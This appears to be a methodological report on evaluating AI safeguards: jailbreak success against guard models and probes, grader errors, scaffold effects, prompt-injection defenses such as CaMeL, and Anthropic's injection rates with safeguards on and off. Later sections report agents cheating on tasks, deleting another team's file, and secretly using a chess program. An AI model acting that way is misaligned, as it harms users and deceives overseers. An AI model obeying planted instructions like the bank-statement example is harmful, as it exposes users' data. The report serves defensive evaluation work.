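The table shows how often attacks on Vicuna succeeded against each safeguard alone. The last column gives the false refusal rate on 100 harmless prompts.

| Safeguard | First attack | Second attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Copy vote | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
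| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Token-anomaly check | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |

Under the first attack, only the guard model made a large difference. The copy vote had a smaller but probably real effect, since 43 attempts succeeded only without it and 15 only with it. The other five safeguards left attack success within the 95% interval for the undefended model, 69% to 79%.

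Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the full stack and a version without the guard, which completes a two-by-two design.

| First attack on Vicuna | Without the other six | With the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Without the guard model | 74% | 57% |
| With the guard model | 3% | 2% |

The guard accounts for 99% of the total gain if added first and 77% if added last, so its Shapley share is about 88%. Once the guard was in place, adding the other six safeguards reduced successful attacks from 9 to 7 in 300, which could easily be chance. They also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 26% to 83%. A developer who reported only the full stack's 2% attack success rate would credit all seven safeguards with a reduction the guard could achieve almost alone.

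The second attack got past the guard on 19% of attempts, compared with 22% when there was no safeguard. The guard's marginal contribution was therefore 3 points, down from 71 under the first attack and too small to distinguish from chance. Greater effort can't explain the drop, because the second attack tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per behavior and the first tried 720.

The refusal-priming prompt made no clear difference to the first attack but cut the second attack's success rate from 22% to 7%, the lowest for any safeguard. The prompt may only slow the attacker's search, which would matter less in the first attack because it had thirty times as many tries. But an evaluator who ran only the second attack would have kept the priming prompt and perhaps discarded the guard, while one who ran only the first would have done the reverse.

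### Repeated runs with no safeguard

To measure co-vulnerability, Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of the 100 behaviors got past each safeguard and correlated the results for each pair of safeguards. For the fifteen pairs that didn't include the guard, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. That looks like good evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

But three independent runs of the same attack on Vicuna with no safeguard had an average pairwise correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than 0.026, while the three correlations between undefended runs differed by up to 0.094. Some behaviors are easier to get from Vicuna than others, so any two runs tend to succeed on the same ones. Accounting for how often each behavior got through without a safeguard reduced the average correlation between safeguards from 0.59 to 0.17.

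The guard's correlations with the other safeguards were 0.01 to 0.11. These low values don't show that the guard covers different weaknesses from the others, because low failure rates limit the correlation. If one safeguard fails 3% of the time and another 72%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.11, even if the second fails every time the first does.

Repeating the undefended run once may not be enough. On Llama-2, the first two undefended runs agreed at 0.50, and no pair of safeguards agreed more closely. A third undefended run agreed with the first two at only 0.24 and 0.17, so the control was too unstable to use.

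The undefended model is just as important when testing whether safeguards fail on the same prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts from their attacks on Vicuna. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so each had a correlation of 1 with the other and with the undefended model. Without the undefended model for comparison, the correlation between the two safeguards would suggest an identical blind spot.

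### Predicting the assembled stack

Counting the behaviors that got past every safeguard when each was tested separately underestimated how many would get past the safeguards combined. For the six safeguards without the guard, this estimate was 47%, but 57% got past the assembled stack. The estimate was also 7 to 9 points too low for four pairs of safeguards, none of which did better than its stronger member alone.

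Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gaps to interactions between safeguards. Their own control suggests a simpler explanation. The attack depends partly on luck, so separate runs don't succeed on exactly the same behaviors. With a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62, two runs against the undefended model would both succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67,

or 67% of behaviors. The method would therefore credit two safeguards that do nothing with a 7-point reduction. That is roughly the size of the gaps for the pairs, and requiring six separate runs to succeed can only lower the estimate further. The stack did let through more than the method predicted, but this isn't good evidence that the safeguards interfered with one another.

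The evidence that the safeguards interact is much better for false refusals, because the harmless prompts were fixed and there was no search. In separate tests, at least one of the seven safeguards led to a refusal on 60 of the 100 harmless prompts. In all three runs, the assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had caused to be refused alone. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the refusal rate predicted from the separate tests was 90%, and the stack's actual rate was 99.5%.

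Two of the safeguards probably explain much of this. The refusal-priming prompt changes the model's instructions, and the copy vote changes the prompt, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. Those 23 refusals result from the combination and can't fairly be attributed to any single safeguard. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder version of this effect in older models that handle images and text. Combining defenses that made a model generally more cautious improved safety but also led to more refusals of harmless queries.

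### A probe that changes with the model

The two models also allow a comparison of policies. Without a safeguard, the first attack succeeded on 74% of attempts against Vicuna and 15% against Llama-2. With the guard model, the rates were 3% and 1%. Switching from Vicuna to Llama-2 therefore lowered the success rate by 59 points without the guard and by about 2 with it. The comparison is not well matched, though, because Llama-2 by itself refused half of the harmless prompts, while Vicuna refused 8%.

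The guard model, the likelihood filter and the token-anomaly check blocked the same share of the tested prompts on Vicuna as on Llama-2. But the middle-layer probe blocked none of the 100 prompts that the first attack produced against it on Vicuna, and 48 of 100 on Llama-2.

For 48 behaviors, the search found no prompt that could get past the probe, but the attack on the undefended Llama-2 had succeeded on only one of them. The probe was mostly blocking attempts that the model would have resisted anyway, so it would be wrong to credit it with stopping 48 attacks.

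As with the probe in Anthropic's production system, changing the model also meant changing the monitor, because the researchers had to train a new probe for Llama-2. The change in blocking could come from the new probe, from differences in the models' activations or from the attack's greater difficulty with Llama-2. An evaluator can still measure what each probe adds to its own model, but can't tell how much of the difference between the two combinations of model and monitor comes from the policy and how much from the monitor.

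Even on one model, a safeguard's block rate does not show how much protection it adds. In the shared-prompt test on Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but its pattern of failures correlated at 0.965 with the undefended model's. The token-anomaly check blocked only 295, but its correlation was 0.520, so it stopped more of the prompts that would have worked on the undefended model.

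### Unequal attacker effort

Alotaibi and Ahmed started each attack on a defended system with the prompts from the undefended run, then continued the search. This is realistic for an attacker who already has working prompts, but it subjected the defended systems to more search than the undefended one. The comparison can therefore make a safeguard look less useful than it is, or even harmful.

This probably mattered little on Vicuna, because the undefended search had already come close to maximizing its objective. It mattered a great deal on Llama-2, where attacks succeeded on 50% of attempts with the copy vote and 15% with no safeguard, making the copy vote appear to more than triple the risk.

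Running the same prompts through both versions removed most of the difference. Prompts developed against the copy vote succeeded on 53% of behaviors with it and 42% without it. Prompts developed against the undefended model succeeded on 17% with the vote and 15% without it. Neither difference is statistically clear. The longer search had mainly found better prompts, which also worked on the undefended model. The original 15% therefore understates how vulnerable Llama-2 is, and if its true rate is at least 42%, its 59-point advantage over Vicuna shrinks to roughly 32 points.

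On Vicuna, the copy vote's measured benefit was 9 points when each version was attacked with prompts developed against it. The benefit was 14 points on the prompts developed against the copy vote and 22 on those developed against the undefended model, which usually give the highest estimate when replayed.

Some evaluators report effort directly. *TRACE* (2026) divides the attacker's average spending per behavior by the success rate and compares the result with that of the undefended model. Suppose an attacker spends 10 units per behavior and succeeds 50% of the time without a safeguard, but spends 40 units and succeeds 40% of the time with one. The success rate has fallen by 10 percentage points, and spending per success has risen from 20 units to 100. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the dollars an attacker would expect to spend before finding a jailbreak that works reliably across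 a subject area. Where no tested method worked well enough, it gives a lower bound of $14,200 with 95% confidence. These measures are better than a success rate alone when search budgets differ.

### Errors by the grader

Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to decide whether each answer was harmful. When the model graded the same answer twice, the two verdicts differed in 4.7% of pairs. Two safeguards that produced identical answers could therefore appear to differ. The researchers avoided this by grading each distinct answer five times and applying the majority verdict wherever that answer appeared.

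The grader also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly ones from successful attacks. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the undefended attack success rate from 74% to 66%. The rate with the guard model would have stayed at 3%, because the grader never refused under the first attack when the guard was on. The guard's measured effect would therefore have shrunk by 8 percentage points because of how missing judgments were counted. The researchers sent these cases to a second grader instead.

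One of the researchers then labeled 618 answers, deliberately chosen to include many difficult cases, without seeing the automated graders' verdicts. The researcher found 494 harmful and the graders found 402, so the reported success rates may be somewhat low. Using the human labels raised the rates by at most 6 points and didn't change the conclusion about co-vulnerability. Errors of this size can't explain the guard's reduction from 74% to 3%, but they could matter for the 9-point effect of the copy vote.

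Other graders make much larger errors. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four of them on 596 answers that people had labeled, about 45% of them as harmful. Based on the published precision and recall, a dedicated classifier would have labeled 53% of the answers harmful, while three small general-purpose models would have labeled 36%, 8% and 3% harmful. Switching from the classifier to the model with the 3% figure would look like a large safety gain even if the answers stayed the same. Better instructions might have improved the general-purpose models, since Gao did not tune them.

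*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) found errors in the opposite direction from those in the Vicuna study. People reviewed 6,642 answers that an automated grader had flagged as harmful and judged only 22% of them harmful. Since the reviewers saw only flagged answers, this shows how many of the grader's flags were false alarms but not how many harmful answers it missed. An attack that generates thousands of answers gives such a grader many chances to flag a harmless one, so a defended system that takes more tries to attack can have more failed attacks wrongly counted as successes.

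Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which grading errors differed between systems. Two kinds of grader frequently mistook a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made such errors with other models. Checking the grader against human labels separately for each version of a system would reveal this problem.

### Small models and strong safeguards

Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat date from 2023 and are far smaller than current commercial models. The study also tested one set of harmful behaviors, using single-turn prompts and two automated attacks. Its figures therefore shouldn't be used to estimate what a guard model adds to a current chatbot.

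Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weakly protected model as their main target because correlations between safeguards can be measured only if attacks sometimes succeed. On Llama-2, by contrast, the full stack let through none of 300 attempts and the guard alone let through 4, so the data can't show whether the other six safeguards contributed anything.

More tests help only if failures are common enough to find. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a test in which 520 independent prompts produce no harmful answers. That result lowers the odds that the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by only 23%. For the same reason, an improvement in the policy can be hard to detect when the combined safeguards are strong. Kaur calculates that an attack much more likely to succeed against an unsafe system than a safe one could distinguish the two in far fewer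 trials, but an attack that succeeds equally often against both would not help, however high its success rate.

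## Agents: controlled comparisons of the same model in different scaffolds

An agent's scaffold often contains its monitor, but it also determines which tools the model has, how a task is split up and what text the model reads. A comparison between an agent and the bare model therefore changes much more than the safeguards. A scaffold can move a safety score in three ways:

- It can change what the model does, for example by making it plan first or by giving it a tool that makes a dangerous action possible.
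- It can add a check, such as a second model that reviews drafts or a rule that blocks certain tool calls.
- It can change the question the model sees, in which case the score can move even if the model is exactly as safe as before.

The final score looks the same whichever of these happened.

### Six models and three scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, on four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. A third benchmark tests for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users to please them. The fourth combines harmful requests, which the model should refuse, with harmless ones that sound harmful.

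Gringras registered the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis afterwards. Gringras added the sycophancy test and one of the models later. Each model received the same 2,617 items directly and through each scaffold, and 60,112 scored answers remained after exclusions.

| Setup | What happens to each item | Change in measured safety |
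|---|---|---|
| Direct access | The model answers in a single call | baseline |
| ReAct | The model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, for up to five rounds | −0.8 points |
| Critic | The same model, with different instructions, reviews the draft, which can then be revised once | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the item into sub-questions, answers them separately and combines the answers | −7.3 points |

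Before the experiment, Gringras decided that a difference of less than 2 points would count as negligible. The differences for ReAct and the critic were both within that margin. Map-reduce clearly exceeded it, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 8.1 points. A difference of that size means about one additional unsafe answer for every 14 items.

The two near-zero results are reasonable evidence that the extra instructions in the ReAct scaffold do little harm, but much weaker evidence about an agent with a shell and a web browser. The ReAct agents had a calculator, a scratchpad and a function that searched only the prompt, and they used a tool in just 24% of the runs with a usable record. The scaffold called the model again only after a tool call, so the other 76% were single calls with extra instructions.

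The critic is the closest thing to a monitor in this experiment. Its instructions told it to look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false answers, which are nearly the same problems the benchmarks measure, but it didn't raise the average. One reason may be that a model reviewing its own answer tends to miss the same problems it missed when writing it. Another may be that three quarters of the items in the refusal benchmark are harmless, so a critic that makes the model more cautious can improve its results on the harmful quarter and worsen them on the rest. The direction of the effect depends on the analysis. Gringras tried 384 alternative combinations of analytic choices, and 74% of them showed a statistically significant improvement from the critic.

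Scaffolds might matter more when the model can act. Gringras cites work by Yin and colleagues on 750 tasks for embodied agents, where the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did.

### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model breaks each item into sub-questions and answers each one in a separate call that contains only that sub-question. The answer options mostly disappeared when the items were split. In a sample of 150 items, markers for the options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step, but in no more than five of the inputs at any later position. The model was therefore answering open-ended questions until the final step, when it received the original item again and had to turn the collected answers into one of the listed choices.

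A change of format can move a score. In a further experiment, Gringras asked five models the same questions with and without answer options. Without the options, the models scored 4.8 points higher on BBQ and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge included for comparison. So the open-ended format doesn't raise scores on every test.

The experiment also used the two-by-two design described earlier to test each format with and without a scaffold. This scaffold gave the *whole* question to three workers and combined their answers. The table shows how many of the 1,100 answers in each condition counted as safe or correct.

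| | Direct access | Scaffold that keeps the question intact |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | 772 (70.2%) | 772 (70.2%) |
| Open-ended | 843 (76.6%) | 837 (76.1%) |

Changing the question format changes the score by about 6 points in either column, while adding the scaffold changes it by at most half a point. An evaluator who compared a bare model on multiple-choice questions with an agent on open-ended ones would have found a gain of 5.9 points and could have attributed all of it to the scaffold.

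Even the 6-point gap may reflect differences in scoring as well as in the model's behavior. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers and compared them with a key, while another language model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras therefore treats the gap as a property of the whole measurement procedure.

The format gap doesn't by itself explain the map-reduce loss, because models scored higher without the options on all three multiple-choice safety benchmarks. A scaffold that hides the options should therefore have looked safer. The loss most likely happens in the final step, where the model has to fit several free-text answers to a question that none of them quite addressed. The scoring also counted an answer as wrong if the software couldn't find a choice in it. The right matched baseline is a map-reduce scaffold whose workers still see the options, and Gringras built one by adding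 the options to every worker's prompt.

If the 7.3-point difference arises because the scaffold drops the answer options, it mostly reflects the multiple-choice format, since people who use agents rarely supply a list of answers. But they do supply context, and a scaffold that drops the options from a test question could also drop a warning or a restriction from a real request.

### Opposite effects on the same questions

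The averages hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy items, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, which average to a gain of 1 point. With about 500 items per condition, chance alone would seldom produce a change of more than 6 points, so both effects are probably real.

Some of this could be because the scaffold garbles the questions. With enough garbling, every model's answers would drift towards the same mixture, raising low scores and lowering high ones. The scores had plenty of room to converge, since the share of non-sycophantic answers ranged from 11% to 49% across models when they were asked directly.

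In Gringras's study, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. But the scaffold figure reflects an average effect, in which a rise for one model cancels a fall for another. For a developer deciding about one model in one scaffold, the effect could be 17 points in either direction. Benchmarks also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to safety. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test, which fits the data better than the idea that scaffolds hardly matter.

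Question format can change which model scores highest. On the sycophancy test, GPT-5.2 scored highest in the multiple-choice version and Opus 4.6 in the open-ended one.

Keeping everything else fixed was difficult. Gringras had to discard 2,000 sycophancy answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced them. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, an error in the scoring code created a false gap of 48 points, which was found only when someone read the answers alongside their scores. Using a simple keyword search to identify refusals would have changed four of five exploratory findings and reversed some of them. Opus 4.6 was one of the models tested and also helped build the test software. The map-reduce result holds when Opus 4.6 is excluded, but Gringras still calls for a replication by another team.

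### The same problem in capability scores

Scaffolds also affect measured ability. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested each of five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for a general assistant that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. The scaffolds were ReAct, a planner-then-executor, and a design with separate planning, acting and reviewing roles. The models had three attempts at each of 139 questions.

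At the harder of the two levels, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points depending on the scaffold. That is a large range for one model, but it is the highest of several estimates. A software fault interrupted many attempts, mainly in the two structured scaffolds. The gap is 28 points if those attempts are excluded and 14 if they are counted as wrong answers. Excluding them seems fairer, unless the fault occurred more often on hard questions, in which case the remaining attempts would overstate the scaffolds' accuracy.

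The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct, the weakest scaffold for Opus at this level, had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Starace had planned to give all three the same tools and acknowledges the confound. Some of the 28 points may therefore be due to the search tool.

The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 4 points at the easier level and 6 at the harder one. These gaps may be due to chance. Each is the highest of three scores minus the lowest, which can't be negative, so chance alone produces a positive gap. A confidence interval that excludes zero is therefore very weak evidence of a real difference.

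At the harder level, the most capable of the three Anthropic models gained the most from the structured scaffolds, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. The scaffold's effect therefore won't necessarily shrink as models improve.

An agent has to be competent to do most kinds of damage, so a scaffold that makes it worse at finishing tasks will usually make it worse at finishing harmful ones. A test that counts only completed harms will record that as a safety gain. Results for an agent defense therefore need two numbers, one for security and one for how much ordinary work the agent still gets done.

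### Defenses in the surrounding code

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, measures both how often attacks on an agent succeed and how often the agent completes its tasks. It simulates an office, a bank, a travel agency and a Slack workspace, with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. The attacks are *prompt injections*, instructions that an outsider hides in material the agent will read, such as an email. Researchers can keep the model fixed and add or remove defenses to see how both measures change.

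Two of the original results, both with GPT-4o, show why task completion needs to be measured alongside attack success. A detector that scanned incoming material for injections cut the attack success rate from around half to about 8%. A *tool filter*, which picks the tools a task needs before the agent reads any outside material and withholds the others, cut it to about 7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 69% of tasks undefended, slightly more with the tool filter, and only 41% with the detector. The detector raised too many false alarms, so part of its security gain came from stopping the agent from working.

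Neither defense made GPT-4o any better at recognizing a hidden instruction. The tool filter blocks attacks by withholding tools the task doesn't need, so it fails when the remaining tools are enough to carry out the attack, as they were in roughly a sixth of the security tests. The attack was also not adapted to either defense, which probably makes both look stronger than they are.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), relies much more on code. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts items such as a date or an address, but it can't call any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the data against security rules before every tool call.

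Suppose a user asks the agent to send a document to the address in the latest meeting notes, and an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes to forward the user's bank statements as well. The program is written before any model reads the notes, so the planted text can't add a step that forwards the statements. It could still supply a false address, so the interpreter checks whether this document may go to that recipient.

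CaMeL's security guarantee comes from the interpreter and its rules, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. If a developer replaced the second model with one that followed every instruction it read, the planted text still couldn't add a step to the program. The interpreter is therefore close to the perfect filter in the theorem by Oh and colleagues. The model writes a program that does the job. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with the guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The model isn't responsible for all of the lost tasks, since some of them need a plan that can change in response to what the agent reads.

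The guarantee depends on rules that someone has to write, and a rule that allows too much can let an attack through no matter how well the interpreter works. Like the LEANGUARD monitor, CaMeL can't stop an attack whose only harm is in the text, such as a false summary of an email, and its AgentDojo score doesn't measure how well the model resists such attacks.

A much simpler version of the idea applies one fixed rule to an agent's tool calls. In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Hung Dang told five models to cheat and found that such a rule cut successful cheats by roughly 79%. Cogent, the publisher, argues in the piece for enforcing security outside the model. The models didn't change, so the reduction is due to the rule, at least when models are told to cheat.

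### What a cheating leaderboard measures

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public ranking of how often agents cheat, as part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The ranking scores 20 models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, the user asked for more space in a shared file store, and an agent deleted a large file that another team was still using.

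The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, but their order means little. Faisal reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, so the lowest rates rest on few incidents. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for example, has an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Noise of that size can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

A rate can depend on the scaffold, the prompts and any checks run by the provider, as well as on the model. A fair comparison of policies should keep these three conditions the same for every model. Gray Swan's summary page gives the rates without stating any of the three, so the ranking alone doesn't establish that they were held constant.

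It is easy to run different models in the same scaffold. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) did this with many models, using a simple agent to test them on its benchmark of cheating on programming problems. This makes the comparison fair, but only for that scaffold. If models can react to a scaffold as differently as Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 did to map-reduce, two models with similar cheating rates could swap ranks in a different scaffold.

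Using identical prompts doesn't make models fully comparable either, because models respond differently to the same instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% as the prompts went from no mention of cheating to explicit prohibitions and a threat of failure, though four models seemed to cheat more when it was prohibited. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so one additional cheat raises a model's rate by more than 4 percentage points. Some of those increases may therefore be chance, but the overall fall is far too large to be. Models could rank quite differently under a bare prompt than under a strict one, with each ranking accurate for its own prompt.

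Whether a model's behavior counts as cheating can depend on how the prompt is worded. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model plays chess in what the prompt describes as a test of its ability. The model used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed it. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself, and the model used the program in none of five games. That result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 45%, but a rate near 100% is very unlikely. The original 20 games can't show whether the model misunderstood the rule or exploited its vagueness. An average over 25 scenarios is less affected by one ambiguous phrase, though several scenarios could share the same ambiguity.

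Provider-side checks are the least visible of the three. A tester who reaches a commercial model over the internet may also be testing the company's classifiers, as happened with Fable 5. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) avoids this confusion by reporting which system it tested. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the testers had the model's cyber classifiers turned off to see what it would attempt when nothing blocked it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) includes the caveat that results without safeguards don't describe the public product. Some developers publish prompt-injection rates both with and without safeguards. Checks of this kind probably matter less for the cheating scores, since a classifier built to spot cyberattacks is unlikely to react when an agent deletes a colleague's file.

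The ranking is therefore good evidence that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, cheated far more than the leading models under Gray Swan's conditions. Differences in training are the most plausible cause of a gap that large across 25 scenarios. The ranking is weak evidence about models a few points apart, and it doesn't predict the cheating rate in a product with its own scaffold, where a rule like Dang's might block most of the cheating whichever model the product uses. The drop from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5 looks like an improvement in the policy, but only if Anthropic's own checks were the same for both models.

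Methods for detecting cheating can miss some cases. AISI uses a language model to find cheating in its own evaluations and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its figures show what its detection tool found, which isn't the same as how a model behaves. A model that hides its cheating better than another will look more honest. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this by planting known loopholes in the tasks, so that software can automatically detect when an agent uses one.

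## Developers' published measurements with safeguards on and off

A *system card* is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, its safety tests and the reasons for releasing it. Anthropic's recent cards report how often prompt injections (hidden instructions, which AgentDojo also tests) succeed with the company's safeguards off and on. Each card covers several models, so readers can use real data to build the two-by-two tables that earlier sections filled with invented numbers.

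Most of the figures below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September. Anthropic released newer versions of Fable and Mythos in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), with their own card, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The Fable and Mythos figures here therefore describe the previous versions.

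The July card covers coding, computer use and browser use. For coding and computer use, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier models, then gives it 200 attempts per scenario against the new ones. The safeguards in these two settings are *prompt injection probes*, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser test uses attacks by professional testers in 129 web environments, with 10 attempts in each. Its safeguard is auto mode, which combines the probes with the classifier that screens the agent's own actions.

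The table gives the results for models that reason before they answer. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt in it succeeds.

| Setting | Model | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios broken, off | Scenarios broken, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
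| | Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| | Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 0.46% | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
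| | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

### The browser test as a two-by-two design

Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8, and both were tested in the same environments with the same safeguards, so their browser results can be compared directly. Replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 lowers the success rate by 27.8 percentage points without safeguards and by 0.08 points with auto mode on. Auto mode lowers the rate by 31.4 points for Opus 4.8 and by 3.7 points for Opus 5.

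The joint gain is 31.5 points. The model is credited with 88% of that, or 27.8 points, if it is added first, and with almost none if it is added second. Its Shapley share is the average of the two cases, 44%, which matches no actual user's situation. A developer who runs the model without auto mode or the probes gets the 27.8 points. A customer who always uses auto mode gets an improvement too small to measure, since 0.08% is one successful attempt in 1,290.

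Auto mode hides large differences between models, which is the concealment problem described in the first section. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 failed on 29.7% of attempts and Sonnet 5 on 0.93%, but neither failed on any with auto mode on.

The zeros are also less precise than they would be if the 1,290 attempts were independent, because successes cluster in a few environments. If every attempt on Opus 5 had the same 3.7% chance of success, ten attempts per environment would have broken about 31% of the environments, but they broke only 8.5%. The useful sample size is therefore closer to 129, the number of environments, and zero breaks in 129 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

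In the table, auto mode brought the failure rate of every model tested to zero or close to it, including one that failed on nearly a third of attempts without it. The Decoder's headline focused on a single model, suggesting that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, though the article adds that the zero holds only with auto mode on.

The card gives browser results with no safeguards and with all of them, but not with the probes alone. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, where the probes are always on, so customers cannot get the version without safeguards. Those deciding whether to turn on auto mode need the probes-only result. In the other settings, the probes stopped 70% of the successful coding attacks on Opus 4.8 and 28% of those in computer use. At those rates, about 9% to 23% of browser attempts would still succeed with the probes alone, and the action classifier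 would have to stop nearly all of them.

Anthropic writes that an attack has to defeat the two layers independently, because one inspects incoming data and the other inspects outgoing actions. That difference is a good reason to expect the layers to have different weaknesses, but it doesn't show that they fail independently. A test with both layers on or both off can't determine whether they do. The browser table also has no column for harmless tasks that auto mode interrupts.

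### When the model and the safeguards improve together

Auto mode is so strong in the browser example that it is nearly a perfect monitor. An earlier chart from Anthropic shows a less extreme case. It covers four models, each with the safeguards on the company's browser agent in three different states, under an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. Two of the models are enough to show the pattern.

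| Successful attacks | No safeguards | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Switching from Sonnet 4.5 with the old safeguards to Opus 4.5 with the new ones would have reduced the rate from 10.8% to 1.4%. The new model accounts for 3.2 of those 9.4 percentage points if counted first and 0.5 if counted second, so its share is between 5% and 34%, with a Shapley value of 20%. The safeguards account for most of the gain by any of these methods.

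The two changes hardly interact when their effects are measured as ratios. The new safeguards stop 82% of the attacks that get past the old ones, with either model. The better model cuts successful attacks by 30% with the old safeguards and 26% with the new. The logarithmic scale is therefore simpler to use here, and on that scale the model accounts for 16% of the safety gain.

The half-point difference between 1.9% and 1.4% could easily be chance, since each cell has between 2,200 and 3,200 attempts. On its own, the column for the new safeguards gives little sign that Opus 4.5 was the more robust model.

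### Attempts and scenarios

Press reports often quote a success rate without saying whether it counts attempts or scenarios, and the two rates can differ widely. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, reports that a single attempt in computer use succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two figures match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of computer-use scenarios in the later cards, so they almost certainly count scenarios. If so, the safeguards' entire measured benefit at 200 attempts is three scenarios.

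A monitor can stop most attacks and still let at least one through when the attacker has 200 attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success without the monitor, and the monitor stops 90% of the attempts that would have succeeded. Each attempt's chance of success falls to 1%, but the chance that at least one of the 200 succeeds is still 87%.

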